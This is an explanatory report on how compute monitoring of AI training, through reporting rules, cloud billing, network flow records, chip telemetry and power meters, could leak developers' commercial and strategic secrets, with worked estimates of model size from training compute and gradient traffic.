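# Leakage of sensitive strategic and commercial information through AI compute monitoring

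## What compute monitoring collects and what counts as a leak

Developers train the most advanced AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months, and only a few companies can afford to do so. This makes computing power, or "compute", one of the easier parts of AI development for outsiders to monitor. Governments, cloud companies and auditors can count chips and ask who uses them and for how long. This can reveal information that developers would otherwise keep to themselves, some of it trade secrets or matters of state. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss the problem in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "Opportunities for leakage of sensitive strategic and commercial information". They worry that a monitoring scheme with poor security, or one that collects too much, will leak the information and hurt the companies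 that supplied it. They add that leaks could undermine trust and make developers race each other harder.

### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions. Each calculation is called an operation, or FLOP. A server, or node, holds several chips, and a cluster is a group of nodes on a fast network that can share a single job. A data center is a building that houses clusters and supplies them with power and cooling.

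During a training run, chips process a large dataset and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference is the later stage, when the finished model answers users. Training a frontier model uses thousands of chips for one long task, with little traffic to the outside world. The compute needed for inference depends on how many copies of the model are running and how fast they answer. Developers also run smaller jobs before training to try out designs, and after it to refine the model on narrower data.

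The total number of operations in a run is its training compute, and the arithmetic is simple:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on using cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators, estimates that 10^26 FLOP would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip at the time, running for 90 days at 34% of peak. Those figures imply a peak of about 6 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. Nvidia rates the fastest H100 closer to 10^15 in the number format common in training, which would reduce the count to about 40,000 chips. The estimate gives the right order of magnitude but is probably not much more precise than that.

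### Reporting, monitoring and verification

In compute reporting, a developer or a compute provider (a company that owns AI chips and lets developers, or its own staff, use them) sends stated facts about computing use to an authority, an auditor or the public. The United States tried this under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, powerful models with potential for harm. Until the Secretary chose other criteria, the duty covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Developers had to report

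- current and planned training, and how they protected it against attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous behaviour.

Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second within one data center, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running at a third of that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about five weeks. The 60,000 H100s in the earlier example would have fallen below the cluster threshold, although they could train a reportable model in three months. The order also directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

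The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) records that companies had notified the Department of Commerce of their test results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. An earlier White House fact sheet, hosted by The American Presidency Project, describes the government as compelling these reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it demand information from industry. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) informed Congress that Executive Order 14148 had revoked the earlier order behind these reports on January 20, 2025, which ended the arrangement. A Commerce Department rule for regular reports was still only a proposal then.

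Compute monitoring means that someone other than the developer observes the computing through billing records, measurements or devices. Cloud companies do this every day without any government asking. To bill accurately, find faults and catch fraud, they collect telemetry, which consists of routine measurements of power draw, network traffic and the like. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and learned that providers often already use such measurements to understand what their customers are running. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on the practice. Holding these records is not the same as reporting them. Heim and colleagues suggest that in many cases providers should keep the records and release them only under existing legal powers such as a warrant.

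Verification is a check of whether a claim is true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security: the prover is the party whose computing is examined, and the verifier is the party that examines it. The verifier has to establish that the prover has described its declared uses of compute accurately, that those uses comply with the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses. Verification usually needs both reports and measurements, because a report can be false and a measurement alone does not show whether anyone broke a rule. The clearest working example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether states comply with nuclear agreements and refers apparent violations elsewhere for enforcement. Verification of AI compute is still mostly at the proposal stage. Baker and colleagues describe six largely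 independent approaches, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff, and say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

### What providers hold already

How much a new monitoring scheme could leak depends on what data was already on record. Heim and colleagues sort this data into five categories, using interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers.

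| Category | Examples | Did providers already collect it in 2024? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of machines requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
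| Node-level | How busy the chips' cores are, traffic to and from chip memory | Some did | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload-level | Code, training data, hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for a run) | No | Does not arise while the provider cannot look |

Billing data shows the most computing a customer could have done with the machines it rented, but not whether those machines ran one large training run, several small ones or a service for users. Distinguishing between these uses is called workload classification, and it generally requires cluster-level or node-level data.

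Whether a provider can collect node-level data depends on the rental arrangement. Many providers run their own software on each server and can take readings from it. A customer who rents "bare metal" controls all the software on the machine, so the provider controls only the network. By design, providers do not ordinarily see workload-level data. Their terms generally say that staff will not look at customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them, and providers typically audit such access.

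The paper applies the term "non-confidential" to the information needed to classify a workload and estimate its compute. That seems premature, since according to one of its footnotes, collecting and analysing certain metadata could expose details of a customer's data. The section on network, power and chip signals covers whether even cluster-level data is harmless.

The table also describes only rented compute. A developer that rents already shares the records in the first few rows with its compute provider, and a reporting rule lets more outsiders see them. A developer that owns its data centers, as Google does, has no outside provider, so any of these records that reaches a regulator may be leaving the company for the first time.

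### What counts as a leak

A leak happens when someone learns a protected fact that the purpose of the monitoring did not require that person to know. A fact is protected if its owner keeps it from others and has a legitimate interest in doing so.

Baker and colleagues define a leak slightly differently, as any unauthorized access, public or not, and they count narrow access for checking agreed rules as authorized. Their definition covers the burglar and the prying official. It less clearly covers an official who reads only permitted files and infers from them something nobody meant to share. That case matters a good deal for compute records, so it is better to ask what a person learned than which file they opened.

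The harm of a leak must be measured against a baseline of what the recipient could have learned without the monitoring. A leak makes no practical difference if the recipient could have found the same fact in a press release or a satellite photograph.

Protected facts can leak by four routes. One is required disclosure, where a rule demands more information than its purpose needs. Sastry and colleagues point out that regulators may ask for details that only a select group of the developer's employees are allowed to see. Their more speculative proposal to give several parties a veto over the riskiest training runs has the same problem, since each party would need to know enough about a run to vote on it.

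Inference is the easiest route to overlook. Someone combines data that looks harmless and works out a fact that no one disclosed. For example, even if an invoice doesn't mention training compute, a reader can multiply the number of chips by the number of days to get an upper limit on it.

Monitoring can make theft more rewarding because it gathers records from many companies in one place. Heim and colleagues judge that a security-conscious provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but they consider the usual measures "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hacking groups.

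The remaining route is misuse by a legitimate recipient, who obtains the information lawfully and then passes it on or uses it for another purpose. Better protection against intruders does not prevent this. According to the same paper, states would have strong incentives to misuse whatever access a monitoring scheme gave them. Some recipients may also have little choice. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services when directed.

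Commercial secrets belong to developers and compute providers. Developers have become more guarded about how they build their flagship models. Sastry and colleagues illustrate this by comparing what OpenAI published about GPT-2 in 2019 with what it published about GPT-4 in 2023. Knowing how much compute went into a model would help a competitor estimate how much money it needs to match it. Providers say little about the location, capacity and operation of their large data centers.

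Strategic secrets belong to states and include activity in military data centers and the progress of a national AI effort. A single fact can be both a commercial and a strategic secret, since a figure that helps a competitor plan its budget can also help a rival government. The personal data of a provider's customers is outside this report's scope and falls under separate laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which protects individuals and places far fewer limits on data about companies.

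The definition works only if the "purpose" is a specific question, such as whether a given run has crossed a given threshold. Executive Order 14110 required reports in order to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Almost any fact about a developer could serve a purpose that broad, so hardly anything a regulator learned would count as a leak.

If a regulator learns only that a company's training run has passed 10^26 FLOP, that is not a leak, because the regulator needs this fact to apply a 10^26 rule. The fact is still protected, since the company may well have wanted to keep it quiet. The notice also reveals little, because it does not show whether the run stopped just past the threshold or reached five times that amount. If a competitor obtains the notice, the fact has leaked, because the rule gave the competitor no need to know it. If an official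 compares the date of the notice with the company's past releases and works out when its next model is due, that is a leak by inference, even though the official was entitled to every document involved.

In the other case, which involves no regulator, an engineer at a cloud company is repairing a customer's network and notices a regular pattern in the traffic between nodes. The pattern depends on how the customer splits its model across many chips, and the engineer deduces which method the customer uses. The engineer had to know which links were failing to make the repair. If the repair did not also require knowledge of the training set-up, the deduction is a leak by inference. If the engineer needed that knowledge to understand the fault, a leak occurs only when someone else learns of it. If the engineer then describes the set-up to colleagues who build a competing model, the route is misuse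 by a legitimate recipient.

The engineer would have seen the same traffic without government oversight, so oversight did not cause the leak, which belongs in the baseline. A monitoring rule would add to that baseline only if it made the provider record more, keep the records longer or show them to more people.

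## What total training compute reveals about model size

Most compute rules depend on a model's total training compute. Heim and colleagues argue that a compute provider can often estimate this from its own records. Many developers keep the number of parameters, or weights, in their models secret, and that number largely determines what a model costs to run. A short formula estimates it from training compute, with an error that ranges from almost nothing to a factor of 15 or more on models whose size is public.

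### From operations to parameters

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software then adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations this takes. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. That makes 6N operations per token, and for D training tokens the total compute C is

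C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text. The omission matters little for models trained mostly on passages of moderate length. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checks the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

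Researchers also differ over what N includes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers, while later work counted it. The dimensions in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) imply that the embedding table holds only about 2 billion of the largest model's 405 billion parameters.

A rival who knows C still has one equation with two unknowns, N and D. The usual way out is to guess the ratio r = D / N, the number of training tokens per parameter. Replacing D with r × N gives C = 6 × r × N², and so

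N = √(C / 6r)

The square root softens mistakes. If the true ratio is four times the guess, the estimate of N comes out twice too high.

### Where the ratio of 20 comes from

For some years the standard guess was r = 20. It comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. One of their methods put the best ratio at 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for every model size they projected, from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters.

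The researchers then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. The ratio was never very firm, though. Another of their methods put the best size for the same compute at 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter.

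Before 2022, developers used far less text per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Since then the ratio has risen well above 20 for many models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 is optimal only for a developer who wants the lowest training error from a fixed training budget. A company with many users also uses about 2N operations for every token its model processes for them, so it can save money by training a small model far beyond that ratio. Meta did this with the smaller Llama 3 models and found that they beat compute-optimal models that cost the same to run.

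Meta's own experiments suggested that the optimum for its largest model was 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. They also showed that performance becomes less sensitive to small departures from the optimum as compute grows, so a developer can make the model a little larger or smaller with almost no loss in performance. A rival who knew the exact optimum could therefore only estimate the size the developer chose.

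### Testing the formula on published models

The table applies r = 20 to five models. The figures for GPT-3 and Chinchilla come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and those for Llama from Meta. The size and token count of DeepSeek-V3 come from its technical report (DeepSeek, 2024). Qwen3-8B is an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, and its figures come from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

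| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute in FLOP | Estimate with r = 20 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 51 billion | 3.4 times too low |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 563 billion | 39% too high |
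| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active, 671 billion in all | 14.8 trillion | 400 per active parameter | 3.3 × 10^24 | 166 billion | 4.5 times the active number, a quarter of the total |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 120 billion | 15 times too high |

The compute figures in this table were calculated as 6 × N × D, so the table tests only the guess about r. Chinchilla's exact match is not evidence for the guess, which came from that model.

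A rival who had run experiments like Meta's and used r = 40 would have estimated Llama's size much more accurately, at 398 billion parameters, which is within 2% of the truth. Using r = 40 would still have given estimates about three times too high for DeepSeek-V3's active parameters and ten times too high for Qwen3-8B.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network is divided into many small parts, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters that a given token uses are called active parameters, and in DeepSeek-V3 they make up about 5.5% of the total. Compute depends on the active number, not the total, so N in the formula has to mean active parameters. The total determines how much memory the model needs, but a developer could double it, keep the active number the same, and report the same C. A rival therefore can't work out the total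 from C, whatever value of r it assumes, unless it also knows what share of the model is active.

Qwen3-8B is a small model with very long training. The formula's error is even larger for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens. It gives about 55 billion parameters, 33 times the actual number. Ratios in *ÜberWeb* range from 125 tokens per parameter to more than 21,000, all for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. No new standard value has replaced 20 tokens per parameter, and one seems unlikely to while developers choose their ratios for such different reasons.

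### What goes into the compute figure

The tests above assume that C covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. A figure reported to an authority may cover more, depending on the counting rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. It is less clear which compute should count as "cumulative".

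Erben and colleagues propose counting every operation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training signals specific to that model in its current state. They would exclude failed experiments, data cleaning and the production of training text that could serve other models equally well. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published this as an external study, which does not represent the Commission's official position.

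The reported total includes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring method rates them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Producing an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, and some attempts may never lead to an adjustment, so 6 × N × D does not give the total compute. If half of a reported total went to reinforcement learning, the formula would overstate N by 41%, even with the right ratio of D to N for pre-training.

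The share of compute used for post-training varies widely. For DeepSeek-V3, all training after pre-training and an extension to longer texts, including reinforcement learning, took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. Erben and colleagues report that post-training took a significant part of DeepSeek's compute when the company trained for reasoning. They add that other developers of reasoning models have shared almost no details. An outsider therefore has little basis for adjusting a compute total to account for post-training.

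Regulators have not settled whether training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. Erben and colleagues would exclude it, but they note that the Act's recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count. Two developers could therefore train identical models and report different totals. The gap could be large, because a developer may generate 100 answers for each one it keeps.

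In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose an 8-billion-parameter student learns to match the probabilities that a 405-billion-parameter teacher assigns to each token. Training the student takes 48 billion operations per token, and running the teacher to make predictions takes 810 billion. If the rule counts the teacher's operations, as the study proposes for at least some forms of distillation, the reported total is about 18 times the compute used to train the student alone. An estimate based on that total would put the student at more than four times its true size, before any error in r.

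Each of these practices can raise C without changing N, and so does long training. For recent models, nearly all the errors therefore make the estimate of N too high. The r = 20 result is probably more useful as a rough ceiling on the number of active parameters than as a best guess, and it sets no ceiling on the total number of parameters.

### Which extra fact helps most

A rival without a reported figure for C can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, utilization and running time, as in the previous section. Utilization is the share of peak speed achieved, and the rival has to guess it unless the developer discloses it. Erben and colleagues put the normal range at 20% to 60%. Meta reached 38% to 43% with Llama 3.1 405B, on up to 16,384 H100 chips.

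Peak speed also depends on the number format. A chip can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. For example, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely in 8-bit format. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with about the same peak speed. An analyst who assumed 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization would calculate 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 17% above 6 × N × D. One who correctly assumed 8-bit numbers but kept the 40% would get 7.7 × 10^24, more than twice the right answer, because DeepSeek used less than 40% of the higher 8-bit peak.

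Knowing the token count, D, would help a rival most, because the rival could then calculate N = C / (6D) without guessing the ratio of tokens to parameters, r. For Llama, this gives 406 billion parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, where the hardware records provide an independent figure for C, the first analyst's total gives 43 billion active parameters, compared with the true figure of 37 billion. Without the token count, the same total gives 179 billion if the rival assumes r = 20.

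When the token count is known, the estimate of model size is proportional to C rather than to its square root, so errors in C carry over in full. The second analyst, whose compute figure was 2.3 times too high, would arrive at 86 billion active parameters, also 2.3 times too high. An accurate compute figure is therefore much more valuable to a rival who already has the token count. For a rival who does not, blurring C, for instance by reporting it in ranges, adds little to the uncertainty that r already creates.

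If C is already known, the number of chips adds nothing to an estimate of N, though it does show roughly how long the run took. At Meta's reported speed, 16,384 chips would have needed about 67 days to train Llama 3.1 405B. If C is unknown, the number of chips and the hours they ran usually give C to within a factor of about two. This adds an error of about 40% in N to the much larger uncertainty about r.

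Price is the least reliable of the three. DeepSeek valued its training at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and dividing the price by the rent gives the 2.788 million chip-hours. An outsider would have to guess the rent. A real invoice may also include other work, such as the earlier research and experiments that DeepSeek's figure excludes.

### What a regulator would collect to check the figure

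Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute calculated both from hardware and from parameters and tokens, so that the regulator could compare the two figures. For 23 models in the research group Epoch's database, the two figures differed by a factor of about 1.4. The researchers treat a more than tenfold difference as implausible and as evidence that a developer has broken the rules.

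This is in tension with Erben and colleagues' own preference for the hardware route in regulation. They prefer it partly because developers tend to regard architecture and dataset size as more sensitive than hardware use. From two totals alone, the regulator would learn little more about the model than from one. But the study would also let the regulator ask for the inputs to each calculation. The inputs to the second are N and D, so in answering, the developer would disclose the model's size directly.

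The regulator appears to get only a modest benefit in return. A developer could understate its compute by a factor of three and still pass a test that flags only tenfold gaps. A dishonest developer could also alter both sets of inputs to make them agree, and the study concedes that comparing a developer's own figures cannot detect fraud.

Cloud records are a more independent check. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the developer's report with the provider's data on the type and size of the job. However, most data centers are outside the EU, access would raise legal problems, and billing data alone would give only an upper limit on compute. They also suggest working backwards from test scores to find models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Neither method requires the developer to reveal N or D.

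### What a rival gets from one figure

If a rival learns only that a model's training used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the most useful thing it can estimate is the cost. On H100s at 20% to 60% utilization, the run would take between 18 and 53 million chip-hours, or $35 million to $106 million at $2 per chip-hour. This estimate requires no assumption about r, and the range is narrow enough to plan a budget around, although it leaves out staff, failed experiments and research.

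Model size is far less certain. The same compute implies 563 billion active parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to active parameters, 126 billion at DeepSeek-V3's and 38 billion at Qwen3-8B's. A rival that knows the model is the company's largest can probably discard the lowest figure. If it also knows that every parameter is active, it might get as close as the 398 billion estimate for Llama. That precision would depend on combining the compute figure with other knowledge, some of which outside researchers already publish.

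The total compute figure does not show what text the developer used, how it divided the work between pre-training and reinforcement learning, or whether the model is a mixture of experts. A mixture-of-experts model with 126 billion active parameters and DeepSeek-V3's ratio of total to active parameters would have about 2.3 trillion parameters in total. An ordinary dense model with 126 billion parameters would take the same compute to train on the same number of tokens.

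## What network, power and chip signals reveal about a training run

Experiments support the claim by Heim and colleagues that providers can classify a customer's job from "non-confidential" data, most of which they already hold. That label is harder to defend, because the network records that identify a job as training also show how the developer has divided the model among its chips and may reveal the model's size.

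As evidence that classification works, Heim and colleagues cite classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs in a public MIT dataset. These reached 95% accuracy at "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". This seems to mean that they identified a job's architecture, which would reveal more than whether the job was training. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

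### Reading a job from its network traffic

The best evidence about network records comes from *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which describes a fault-finding tool from researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud. The tool works out how a cloud platform's customers train their models, using only records of network traffic and a map of which chips sit in which machine. For privacy reasons, customers do not tell the platform how many machines a job uses or how they have divided the model, which makes it hard for the platform's engineers to find out why a job has slowed down. LLMPrism reconstructs these details to help them.

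Network switches copy part of each packet to a separate server, which compiles a record of each flow's start time, duration, size, sender and receiver, and the switches it passed through. The record contains no model weights or training text.

LLMPrism can learn so much from this list because large training jobs follow regular patterns. Developers divide the work in three ways, often all at once:

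- In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different pieces of text. At the end of each step, the copies combine their gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each parameter, so that they all make the same change.
- In pipeline parallelism, successive layers of the model sit on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations within a layer. This takes so much traffic that developers usually keep it inside one machine.

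The software then works through six steps.

1. It puts any two chips that exchange traffic into the same group, since chips in different jobs do not talk to each other.
2. It merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines. Traffic inside a machine never reaches the switches, so the chips of one job can first appear as several separate groups.
3. It divides the traffic between each pair of chips into training steps. The pauses between steps are much longer than those within a step, and a statistical test marks a boundary when it is more than 95% confident of a change.
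4. It labels each link between two chips. Pipeline traffic normally consists of flows of one size, while gradient traffic comes in several sizes.
5. It corrects the labels. If chip A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group, so any link between them that it labelled as pipeline traffic must be wrong.
6. It rebuilds the timeline for each chip. Every step ends with a burst of gradient traffic, and the software treats the gaps between messages as time spent calculating.

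Jiang and colleagues tried the first two steps on an internal cluster of 2,880 chips. LLMPrism found 19 training jobs from one minute of traffic, and they checked this result by hand with the internal customers. They tested the labels on five internal jobs of 1,024 chips each, whose real set-up they knew. LLMPrism labelled every link correctly from one minute of records. Without the corrections in step 5, it labelled 96% correctly from one minute and 99.6% from ten. For another job of 1,024 chips, they compared the rebuilt timeline with the job's own logs and found an error of at most 0.3%.

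The platform, which serves hundreds of internal users and partner companies, has used LLMPrism since October 2024, and its engineers have confirmed most of the slowdowns the software reported. That is strong evidence that the method is practical, but the 100% figure comes from only five jobs on the researchers' own platform, where no one was trying to hide anything. The researchers tested internal jobs because privacy rules kept them from seeing other customers' configurations. In daily use, the software infers those same configurations without customers disclosing them.

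The output also reveals information that Jiang and colleagues did not set out to find. The number of chips in a data-parallel group equals the number of copies of the model, and dividing the job's total chips by that number gives the number of chips per copy. The timeline shows how long each step takes and when the job stalls.

The platform's engineers need these details to find faults, but a regulator who only wants to know whether a job is training does not. If a rule required the provider to hand over raw flow records, or if inspectors installed their own network taps, the regulator would also learn the developer's set-up.

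### Estimating model size from gradient traffic

Flow records contain most of what someone would need to estimate a model's size, though Jiang and colleagues do not attempt this. The following example is this report's own calculation.

Take a model with 405 billion parameters. The developer spreads each copy over 128 chips and stores each gradient in two bytes. Each chip is then responsible for 3.16 billion parameters, which have 6.3 GB of gradients. The copies combine their gradients by a common method called ring all-reduce, in which chips pass pieces of the data around a circle. On the first trip around, the chips add up the gradients, and on the second they pass on the totals. Each trip moves almost the full 6.3 GB, so each chip sends about 12.7 GB per step:

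traffic per chip ≈ 2 × bytes per gradient × parameters ÷ chips per copy

An observer who sees 12.7 GB can reverse the sum:

parameters ≈ 12.7 GB × 128 ÷ (2 × 2 bytes) ≈ 406 billion

With n copies of the model, the exact factor is 2(n − 1)/n rather than 2. A cluster of 16,384 chips would hold 128 copies, so using 2 would make the estimate too low by less than 1%.

Such a burst would be easy to see. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding faults in training jobs at ByteDance, mentions network cards that carry up to 400 gigabits per second. At that speed, 12.7 GB takes about a quarter of a second to send.

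The estimate depends on guesses about how the developer's software works. The table shows what the observer would conclude about the same 405-billion-parameter model if those guesses were wrong.

| What the developer really does | Traffic per chip per step | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses two-byte gradients and ring all-reduce, as assumed | 12.7 GB | 405 billion |
| Stores gradients in four bytes | 25.3 GB | 810 billion |
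| Uses network switches that add up the gradients themselves | 6.3 GB | 203 billion |
| Keeps a slice of the weights on each chip and fetches the rest twice per step | 19.0 GB | 608 billion |

An observer can mismeasure the traffic in other ways. Chips may combine their gradients along a branching tree instead of a ring, so that some send much more than others. The group's total stays the same, so the observer should add up the traffic from the whole group rather than measure one chip. Deng and colleagues point out that the software splits each transfer over several flows, which may take different routes, so records from only some of the switches would miss part of the traffic. If two copies of the model share a machine, the traffic between them never passes through the switches.

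This method is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models. Developers often spread the experts over the chips differently from the rest of the model, so there is no single number of chips per copy to put into the formula. Sending tokens to the right experts also adds other traffic between chips. However, gradient traffic includes the experts that a given token does not use, so the method targets the total number of parameters, which training compute cannot reveal.

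Each mistake in the table changes the estimate by a factor of two or less, although two mistakes together could change it by more. The previous section's estimate from training compute was 15 times too high for Qwen3-8B. For an ordinary dense model, gradient traffic therefore looks like a much better guide to size than total compute, but no published test on a real job appears to confirm this.

Someone who knew both a model's parameter count (N) and its training compute (C) could estimate the number of training tokens (D) from C ≈ 6 × N × D. For example, 406 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP give about 15.6 trillion tokens, which is what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. Any error in either figure carries over to the token count. A compute provider is the outsider most likely to have both figures, because it carries the network traffic and can estimate compute from its billing records.

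Mycroft, the ByteDance tool for debugging training jobs, runs inside the job and uses a modified communication library to record the name of each communication operation and the size of the message. An observer with these records would not have to infer from flows whether the chips were combining gradients or fetching weights. A monitoring rule that required such logs would expose much more than one that required only a list of flows.

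### What chip readings and power add

Chips also have built-in sensors and counters that track their own operation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that recent Nvidia chips provide as standard, each taken once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the machine.

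Utilization shows how busy the chip was, so it gives a better compute estimate than billing hours alone. Power is a rough check on this, but Heim and colleagues warn that it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Memory use gives only an upper limit on the number of parameters a chip holds, because programs often reserve memory they do not need. At two bytes per parameter, a chip with 80 GB of memory can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and far fewer during training, when it must also store gradients and other working data.

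Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs of 162 different jobs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to Nvidia's B200, with at most eight chips in a machine. Their classifier distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2% accuracy, and did almost as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty. On a type of data-center chip that was not in its training data, its accuracy was usually still above 90% if it had been trained on another data-center chip, but often fell below 50% if it had been trained only on a consumer chip.

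The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training jobs as training. Out of 1,000 such jobs, that would be about 30 customers with nothing to report. If the provider or regulator then asked them for more detail, the classifier's mistakes would cause companies to disclose information.

Rahman and Tajdari call these readings privacy-preserving because they include no weights, training data or hyperparameters. The readings do exclude these, but so do LLMPrism's flow records. What someone can infer from the data matters more, and that seems to be much less for once-a-second readings than for network flows.

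#### How often the meter takes a reading

How much a power meter reveals depends heavily on its sampling rate. *Minos* (2026), a study of power use on large computing clusters, compares an AI model answering requests with a scientific program on the same type of chip. The AI model caused power spikes throughout the run, while the scientific program left the chip nearly idle between occasional large bursts. An average, median or peak value is not enough to describe either job. For the same reason, a monthly energy total reveals much less than a second-by-second record.

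In each step of a training run, the chips first calculate at high power and then exchange gradients at lower power, so power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter for a whole facility could detect this cycle, which they assumed repeats about once a second. A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to track it, so one that samples once a second either misses the cycle or shows a false, slower one. With two or more readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

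These results come from simulated power data, and the assumed rhythm may be too fast for the largest jobs. By the 6 × N × D formula, a 405-billion-parameter model training on 16,384 H100s at 40% utilization, with 16 million tokens per step, would take about six seconds per step. That is slower than any rhythm Kimpson and colleagues searched for, although a meter that takes one reading per second could easily track it. They note that an inspector could extend the search to slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of data.

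The facility meter also reacts to any other load with a similar cycle. It directly reveals the length of a training step and when training starts, stops or stalls. It does not reveal the size of the model.

Rahman and Tajdari succeeded with one reading a second because they had nine measurements from the chip itself, rather than one from a whole building. Their classifier uses the typical levels of the readings and how they vary over several seconds, so it does not need to detect each step.

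Sensors on a chip's power cable can pick up much finer detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current to a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. The current is a side channel, meaning a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something about its content. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other programs, and could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. The moment when the chip updates the model's weights stood out most, because the chip is then mainly moving data to and from memory and draws current in a different pattern.

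Almost all the useful information was in patterns that repeat fewer than 20,000 times a second. Keeping only one reading in 256 barely affected the result. The sensor therefore collected far more data than the three-way classification needed, and the extra data might contain other secrets.

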